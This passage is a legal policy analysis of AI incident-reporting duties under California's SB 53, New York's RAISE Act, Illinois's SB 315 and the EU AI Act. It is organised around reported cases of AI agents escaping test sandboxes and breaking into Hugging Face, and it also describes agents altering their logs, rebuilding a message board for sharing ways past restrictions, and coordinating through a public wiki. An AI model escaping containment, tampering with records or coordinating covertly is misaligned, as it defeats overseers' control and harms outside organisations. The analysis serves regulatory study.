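OpenAI disclosed even less about other incidents. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of that number. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

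None of those 80 events would necessarily have required a report, because a loss of control is reportable on that ground only if someone is hurt. California learned the number because its attorney general investigated.

Even that investigation has not produced a full account. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and will continue to work constructively with his office.

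### What followed without a notice

Publicity prompted most of the reactions that a legislature might want a reporting duty to produce. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress asked the company for key records, with little success. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The Next Web reports that the company delayed its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

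OpenAI also moved its tests into more isolated environments, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring. It is unclear how much of this came from publicity and how much from alarm inside the company at what its agents had done. The case shows that a developer can change its conduct substantially after an incident that, in the state's view, it had no duty to report. But OpenAI had little chance of staying silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

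The state's own lawsuit did not depend on a report either. Bonta sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. To win the unfair competition claim, he must show that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and he points in particular to its assurances that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. He seeks penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, and the surrender of profits from the practices. He also seeks court orders, which could matter more than the money because they would force OpenAI to change those practices.

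The act's other duties may also apply where incident reporting does not. In September the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer's broken promise about its own safety procedures is easier to prove than the five conditions of the deception category, because the promise is in writing.

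State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident if Newsom had not vetoed it. Calvin claimed only that the earlier bill would have let the state begin work on compulsory audits, which might have exposed the sandbox's weaknesses before July.

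### Proposed repairs

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI published its own proposal on 21 August. The Next Web reports that it would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

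The July attack would fit that description, since the agents bypassed Hugging Face's security and reached customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, and compulsory monitoring would also address that problem. But the proposal protects third parties, so it would leave out agents that disable their own developer's monitoring without accessing anyone else's systems. California would need a separate rule to learn of cases like the one OpenAI described in October.

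Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives, since it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, said the new requirements could form a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller developers. He added that the protections might still be necessary. His concern would be stronger if California extended the duties to smaller models, since a developer that can afford training on the scale SB 53 now covers can probably afford to monitor it.

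Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced capability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was harmed. Deception would still be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary, so the Hugging Face attack would qualify regardless of what the agents had done to their logs.

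Arnold and Llerena justify this breadth by arguing that a company can easily fill in a short form for many events, and that a legislature can reserve narrow definitions for longer and more expensive disclosures. The argument is persuasive about the burden on companies but deals less with the burden on the agency, which must read every form and pick out the serious ones. Their other proposals partly meet this objection. They want agencies to have narrow authority to revise the reporting rules as they learn, so that agencies could drop types of event they already understand well. They would also allow periodic reports on less urgent events and give officials investigative powers to obtain details that a form leaves out.

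*Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The report therefore recommends that California ensure that the government gets sufficient information on serious incidents, and it treats the sorting of incoming reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. The July attack was among the most informative AI incidents of the year, but on the official reading, SB 53 did not require anyone to report it.

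California's own recommendations followed on 18 November and go beyond a shorter deadline and a wider definition. Licensed outside evaluators would have continuing access to developers' models and would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. That would prevent developers from setting limits like those OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood. The state might also assign evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

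The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES in writing the recommendations, which would widen the limits that Cal OES had defended two months earlier, in September. This is the closest the state has come to reconsidering, but the proposal would change the law for future incidents and does not alter Snow's assessment of the July attack.

Legislators did pass related measures in 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. He also ordered agencies to implement both faster. As his office describes them, neither measure changes the definition of a critical safety incident.

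The wider reporting duty still needs legislation. A few weeks after the recommendations came out, Wiblin said in his podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that "none of it is law yet." Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on a bill when he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to act now by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects little danger from Congress and thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk.

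## New York and Illinois: a shorter deadline and the same narrow event

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that both states define the term exactly as California does, so a theft of model weights that injures nobody will go unreported there too. The deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

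New York's Legislature first passed a wider definition in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores took his inspiration for the bill from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

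### New York's clock

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Governor Hochul had wanted California's 15 days and a duty limited to definite incidents, but legislative leaders won both points, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Fisher Phillips's *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

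Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose agent escaped from a test network and edited its own activity log, builds the model partly at an office in New York, so that both states' laws apply.

| If the clock starts with | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| The alert, 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| The engineer's confirmation, 4 March | 7 March | 19 March |
| The lawyers' conclusion, 20 March | 23 March | 4 April |

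The company can argue for a 4 April deadline in California because SB 53 does not say what counts as discovery. It would struggle to defend a 23 March deadline in New York, where the test is what the known facts would lead a reasonable developer to believe, even if the company's lawyers are still undecided. By 4 March the company knew that the agent had left the network and altered its log. If that was enough for a reasonable belief, the report was due on 7 March, four weeks before the latest date the company could argue for in California. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to assess whether they must report while they investigate, and not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

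Courts would probably not read the word "or" as letting a developer choose between the two starting points, because they usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. If developers could choose, any company could delay the deadline by delaying its determination, and the reasonable-belief clause would do nothing.

The company could still delay its report. An act of deception is reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company could say that an altered log gave it no reason to believe the risk had increased that much until specialists had assessed what the agent could do. The new deadline therefore makes it harder to delay by disputing what happened than by disputing how dangerous it was. It also doesn't address slow detection. If New York's rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI first had grounds for a reasonable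 belief on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it told the public.

New York also copied California's requirement that developers warn the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty begins only when the developer "discovers" an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't include the reasonable-belief wording, so a company that strongly suspects such a risk but has not confirmed it could argue that it owes only the slower report.

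Arnold and Llerena doubt that every incident needs to be reported this quickly. They think a few severe incidents call for a rapid response, but that a company dealing with something like the Hugging Face attack could have longer, so that it can concentrate on containing the damage. This is a weak objection to New York's present form, which asks for the same four short items as California's and lets developers amend their answers later. The objection would be stronger if the state started asking for detailed accounts within 72 hours.

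### A regulator that can write rules

The reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, with more staff due in the following weeks and months (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

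DIGIT must review every developer's report and consider sending it to the attorney general. It can forward reports to other agencies more freely than Cal OES can, because it may, but need not, consider trade secrets and security risks. The bill's sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that New York's law "expands access to critical safety incident reports". Any wider access is only for officials, since the final text exempts the reports from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymized annual summary from 2028.

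DIGIT can also adopt rules, the largest difference from California apart from the deadline. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it consider additional reporting requirements, such as information gathered after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore ask for the cause, the number of people hurt and the repairs, all of which California's form omits.

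It is less clear whether the department could require reports of near misses. The list of possible requirements is open-ended, but legislators defined "critical safety incident" themselves, and a developer would probably argue that a rule covering harmless escapes changes that definition. The department's guidance so far, as the National Law Review describes it, deals with filing: registration, amended reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

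Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a state portal that is already open. They must name their major owners and three contacts, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should make it much clearer whom the law covers. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, though a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

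A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill legislators first passed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). As in California, smaller frontier developers must report but face no civil penalty if they don't. Only the attorney general can sue, and her office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

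The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and a company that built and tested such a model entirely in California could argue that it did not have to report to New York.

### The definition that New York gave up

The first version of the RAISE Act, as Willkie summarised it, defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm (the bill's term for a large-scale disaster) or an incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the events that could provide this evidence: autonomous behaviour by a model, release of its weights or unauthorised access to them, a failure of controls, and unauthorised use. The first version already included the 72-hour limit and the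 reasonable-belief test.

The first version had a warning-based trigger for all of these events, but the amended act has one only for deception. The table shows how both versions apply to the Hugging Face attack and to the hypothetical incidents used earlier to test California's law.

| Event | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
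| A model attacks a power grid, and engineers stop it after $30 million in damage | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
| A hospital robot ignores the stop button and breaks a nurse's wrist | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Agents escape from a test and break into Hugging Face | Probably reportable | Uncertain |

The amended definition covers fewer warnings but more minor injuries. The first version would probably have excluded a broken wrist, because it is only slight evidence that a disaster has become more likely. The amended version includes one if staff had lost control of the model.

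The Hugging Face attack fits at least two of the kinds of event in the first version, because the agents acted autonomously and the controls meant to confine them failed. That version did not require deception, so OpenAI could not have avoided the duty by showing that the agents hid nothing from it. OpenAI would still have had to consider whether the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

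The doubts that Arnold and Llerena raised about increased risk also apply to the first version. But that version, as Willkie summarises it, did not require the increase to be material. Together with OpenAI's description of the attack as a warning shot, this makes a duty to report seem more likely than not.

Senator Wiener claims that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. SB 1047 contained safety reporting mandates, and Bores modelled his bill on it. If the two bills defined an incident in much the same way, Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI could still have disputed the risk. His claim that the older approach would have covered more is stronger, because that approach would have removed the dispute over deception, which has taken up most of the discussion of SB 53.

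Still, a harm-based trigger has the advantage that a company can usually establish whether someone was injured, and a regulator can check afterwards. A warning-based trigger asks the company to judge a danger that nobody can measure precisely, so one developer might report every escape from a sandbox and another might report none. But Arnold and Llerena object that if only deaths and massive damage are reportable, officials will learn little from the reports that they don't already know. A company's report of a disaster already on the news adds some detail, but the state might have no other way to find out about a stolen model.

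The first version partly solved the problem of judgment. It named events that engineers can observe, such as a failure of controls, but made reporting depend on what the event showed about risk. Dropping that condition for the most serious events, such as the theft of model weights, would have given companies a clearer rule and the state more reports.

### The reasons for narrowing

Hochul's main stated reason was vagueness. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she wrote that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She was writing about the whole bill, but the criticism applies fairly to a phrase like "increased risk of critical harm", and almost as well to the wording that replaced it. Companies now have to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" and "deceptive techniques", and the act defines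 neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control". The amendments reduced the number of events that require this kind of interpretation but did not make it much easier.

Her other complaint is that the bill is burdensome, which is a better argument against its safety plans and public disclosures than against its incident reports. Because the report form is so short, the work lies in investigating and classifying doubtful events. A longer list of doubtful events would add to that work, though a careful company would have to investigate an escaped agent anyway.

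The amendments also brought New York's law into line with California's. Companies that operate nationally can classify an event once under a single definition, and opponents of state AI laws have less reason to complain of a patchwork of state rules. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but it explains the choice of the narrow definition only in that California had enacted its law first. A shared definition is also slower to correct. If California's legislators adopt the wider definition that state agencies recommended in November, New York and Illinois will have to amend their statutes to match, unless DIGIT can achieve something similar by rule.

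New York set a 72-hour deadline instead of matching California's, which is 12 days longer. A company with an event that qualifies in both states will have to prepare its report by New York's deadline, so California's extra time will help it little.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same template.

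| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Public accounts differ on when Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts to run. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told the radio station Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents within 72 hours "of them occurring". Taken literally, that would have made OpenAI six days late in reporting the Hugging Face attack on the day it traced the intruders. The Daily Herald counts from when the developer identifies the incident, which is more plausible because a company cannot report what it has not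 found. The newspaper also says that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm", but three of the four categories exclude near misses because they require harm that has already happened.

Illinois requires companies to send the ordinary report directly to the attorney general as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat With Tough New Safety Law* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. The official who can sue will therefore learn of an incident within days, without relying on another agency to pass on the report. But a company may write a more guarded report if it knows a prosecutor will read it.

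The most important addition in the Illinois bill is an audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as requiring independent third-party audits every year, with rules on auditors' access, audit reports, record retention and publication of results. In California and New York, nobody outside the company routinely checks its decision that an event did not qualify. An auditor reviewing compliance in Illinois would have good reason to ask which events the company considered and rejected. In the hypothetical case, the auditor could compare the engineer's note of 4 March with the date of the report.

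An audit might come almost a year after the incident, and a company that never detected an escape may have no record of it. But even before an audit takes place, the prospect of one gives managers a reason to record their decisions, including decisions not to report.

Some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticise these restrictions, arguing that a surprising result is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Since the most capable models are often unreleased, these assessments may contain more about new dangers than the incident reports do. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

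### Proposals to widen the duty or override it

Some New York legislators want to restore a warning-based trigger. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill called RAISE Act 2.0. It would require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A company might then have to file a report because a test showed that its new model was much better at hacking, even if no accident had occurred. The first RAISE Act required reports only after an incident. Hochul's objection would apply to the new bill too, because "significant" is no more precise than the wording she rejected.

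Unlike the present act, the bill would also have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and it would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a company uses for training. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that penalties would accumulate daily, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act, but accounts of her announcement do not show her committing to a wider trigger.

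An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine thinks New York's and California's laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that a draft bill from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to set a national minimum that states could exceed. They warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

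There is a reasonable case for reporting to a federal agency, since states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security, as Arnold and Llerena note. A draft bill that Anthropic has promoted would make the Commerce Department the recipient. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the department of an impending disaster, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model's release. The evaluator would make the report, so the company could not avoid it by classifying the event differently. But the threshold is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so lesser dangers would not have to be reported.

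New York and California can each let developers comply with state reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Under California's version, the state might receive no notice of an incident. New York prevents this by requiring developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it. If Congress overrode the state laws altogether, New York could lose those copies too.

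## The European Union: serious incidents and general-purpose AI models

Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

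The duty covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and the act presumes that one poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the EU duty can apply to developers that no state law covers. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

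### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a failure or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes, even indirectly, at least one of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
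- serious harm to property or the environment.

This trigger is based on harm and has no equivalent of the deception category in the state laws. But the harm can be much smaller than a catastrophe. California would probably require no report in the earlier example, where a model attacks a power grid and does $30 million in damage before engineers stop it. The EU definition has no billion-dollar minimum, so the same attack would probably count as serious harm to property. An infringement of fundamental rights also counts, even if it causes no physical harm.

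The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that produces the system's output. The company that built the model may not be able to see directly what went wrong in someone else's product.

The same definition applies under Article 73, which separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes general-purpose models. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly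 interferes with those rights on a large scale. One example is credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.

Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The postponement does not affect Article 55.

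### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the consequences of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
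|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The Code's cybersecurity deadline applies when an intruder or the model itself removes the model's weights, an event that the act's definition does not mention. A signatory would therefore have five days to report that thieves had copied its weights, even if nobody was hurt. California, New York and Illinois would not require a report of that theft.

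This addition is open to some legal doubt. The Code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority over any competing reading, and the theft of model weights is not clearly "serious harm to property", because the developer still has its own copy. A signatory could argue that a breach becomes a serious incident only when one of the four listed harms follows. The five-day deadline would still have a purpose on that reading, because it would cut the time for reporting a breach that damaged property from 15 days to five. But the plainer reading of the Code is that a serious breach counts as a serious incident even if none of those harms follows.

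The Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a cyberattack than a death, possibly because an attack can continue or spread while the company prepares its report, whereas establishing whether a model contributed to a death may take longer. Each deadline depends on an event that has already happened, so the Code has no counterpart to the states' 24-hour warning of imminent danger. It lets signatories miss the deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

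### Awareness and causation

The period begins when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A developer might read about a cyberattack in the news and learn only later that its own agents were responsible. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI first became aware on 20 July that its models were involved, its initial report was due by 25 July.

In the earlier hypothetical case of the escaped agent, suppose that the company has signed the Code and that the agent broke into the other firm's server. The company's report would be due by 9 March, five days after the engineer's confirmation on 4 March. The lawyers' two weeks of argument would not extend the deadline, because the period under the Code starts when the company knows that its model was involved, whatever it has concluded about the law. The company could still dispute whether the breach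 was serious.

A signatory must report if it establishes a causal link between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The link may be indirect. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, and a gang then uses that software to shut down a hospital's computers. The model's developer would have to report if it learned of the model's role and thought it reasonably likely that the software caused a death.

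The Code is less clear about when the deadline starts for a company that only suspects its model was involved. Its wording on suspicion covers the link between the model and the harm, but the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. A developer that had found suspicious traces in its logs, but had not yet matched them to the victim's records, could argue that the period had not begun. That argument would be harder to make under New York's reasonable-belief test.

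Signatories also have to look for incidents. Measure 9.1 commits them to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and other companies how to report problems. The drafters explain in a recital that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and a company may lose or overwrite it before realising an incident has happened. Signatories therefore agree to keep relevant records in advance. These provisions make deliberate ignorance harder to defend than it is in California, where each developer writes its own procedure for identifying incidents.

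### From the first report to the last

The initial report must cover seven matters, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- the material that shows the model's part in the incident;
- what the company has done or plans to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

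A company that lacks some of this information must state in its report what is missing. This partly answers the objection that a short deadline forces companies to report before they understand an event. The AI Office would learn of the incident within days and could see which facts were still missing. In California, by contrast, a developer may file its four short items and send the state nothing further.

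The Code requires companies to provide two more items later. One is a root cause analysis, including the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The other is any connected pattern the company noticed while monitoring the model after release, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not require a report, but a company that has a serious incident must disclose any related near misses it detected.

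Once the company has resolved the incident, it stops sending four-weekly updates and has 60 days to submit the final report. Under the Code, resolving an incident means adopting measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company is the first to judge when it has done this. It has little reason to delay, because the updates continue until then, but it could declare the incident resolved too early with little consequence unless the AI Office checks. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

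The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Both the Commission and the Code state that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But this gives the company no immunity, and a root cause analysis that describes failed safeguards could still help the Commission prove a breach of another duty.

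### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider signs the Code. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance, but the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

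A provider that has not signed the code of practice must show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act by other adequate means. It could write its own procedure for detecting and reporting incidents, with different deadlines, and explain why they avoid undue delay. If a non-signatory reported a cyberattack after nine days, it would have missed no deadline that it had agreed to, so the Commission would have to show that nine days was too long in the circumstances. A signatory that took nine days would also be liable only under the act, but it would struggle to defend the delay because it had accepted five days as the standard.

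### Whether the act covers the Hugging Face attack

The attack easily fits the Code's cybersecurity category but is harder to fit into Article 3(49), since nobody died and the intruders did not disrupt critical infrastructure. They did access five customer datasets, and if these contained personal data, the intrusion might have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. One could also argue that the attack caused serious harm to property, depending on how much it cost Hugging Face.

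A larger dispute concerns research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and the model was unreleased. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents from these tests.

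In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians reach the opposite conclusion about Hugging Face but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Both points are supported by Arnold and Llerena's observation that only one of the two models behind the agents was unreleased. Testing the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not research "before" release if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. But the Code requires a report even if a model's involvement led to the breach only indirectly, and it is difficult to separate the roles of two models in the same attack. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, this argument for reporting would not have been available.

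MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. Treating the escape as a real-world test would bring the attack under the act. But the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation whose purpose is to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend such a trial. Anthropic's case is slightly closer to the definition because its test did take place on the real internet, although nobody intended it to. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the Claude model internet access when it should have been working in a simulation.

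The Code offers some support for applying the reporting duty to unreleased models. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital specifies that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI accepted this wording when it signed. But a voluntary code cannot override an exemption in the act, so the wording is better evidence of what signatories promised than of what the law requires.

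OpenAI probably had to report the attack, mainly because a released model took part. The case for required reporting would be much weaker if only an unreleased model had escaped.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings that it may not have had to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Küsters describes how OpenAI found and reset the message board where the agents shared ways past their restrictions, and how a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. These events would have started the five-day period only if they were serious breaches themselves. If they were near misses, OpenAI did not have to report them, even though a report at that point could have led someone to stop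 the test.

### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Herbosch. It is unclear whether the disclosure arrived by 25 July and whether it was a formal incident report. An informal conversation would not have to include the seven items or commit the company to updates.

OpenAI did file a report on a different case. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to exchange results and leave clues for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site (EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*). On 7 September, three days after the case became public, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when.

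The filing date would help show why OpenAI filed. Its leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the report reached Brussels during those weeks, the duty to report, or at least OpenAI's wish to comply with it, gave regulators information that the public did not yet have. If it arrived only after the researchers published, publicity more likely prompted the filing.

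It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. As The Next Web observes, nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki's takeover, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. A company unsure whether it must report an event may prefer to do so when the fine for not reporting could be large.

OpenAI did not do so every time. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The headline presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

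### What the Commission can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to respond to a report with binding demands. It can require documents and information, and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access that may include the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cal OES has none of these powers when it receives a report under SB 53.

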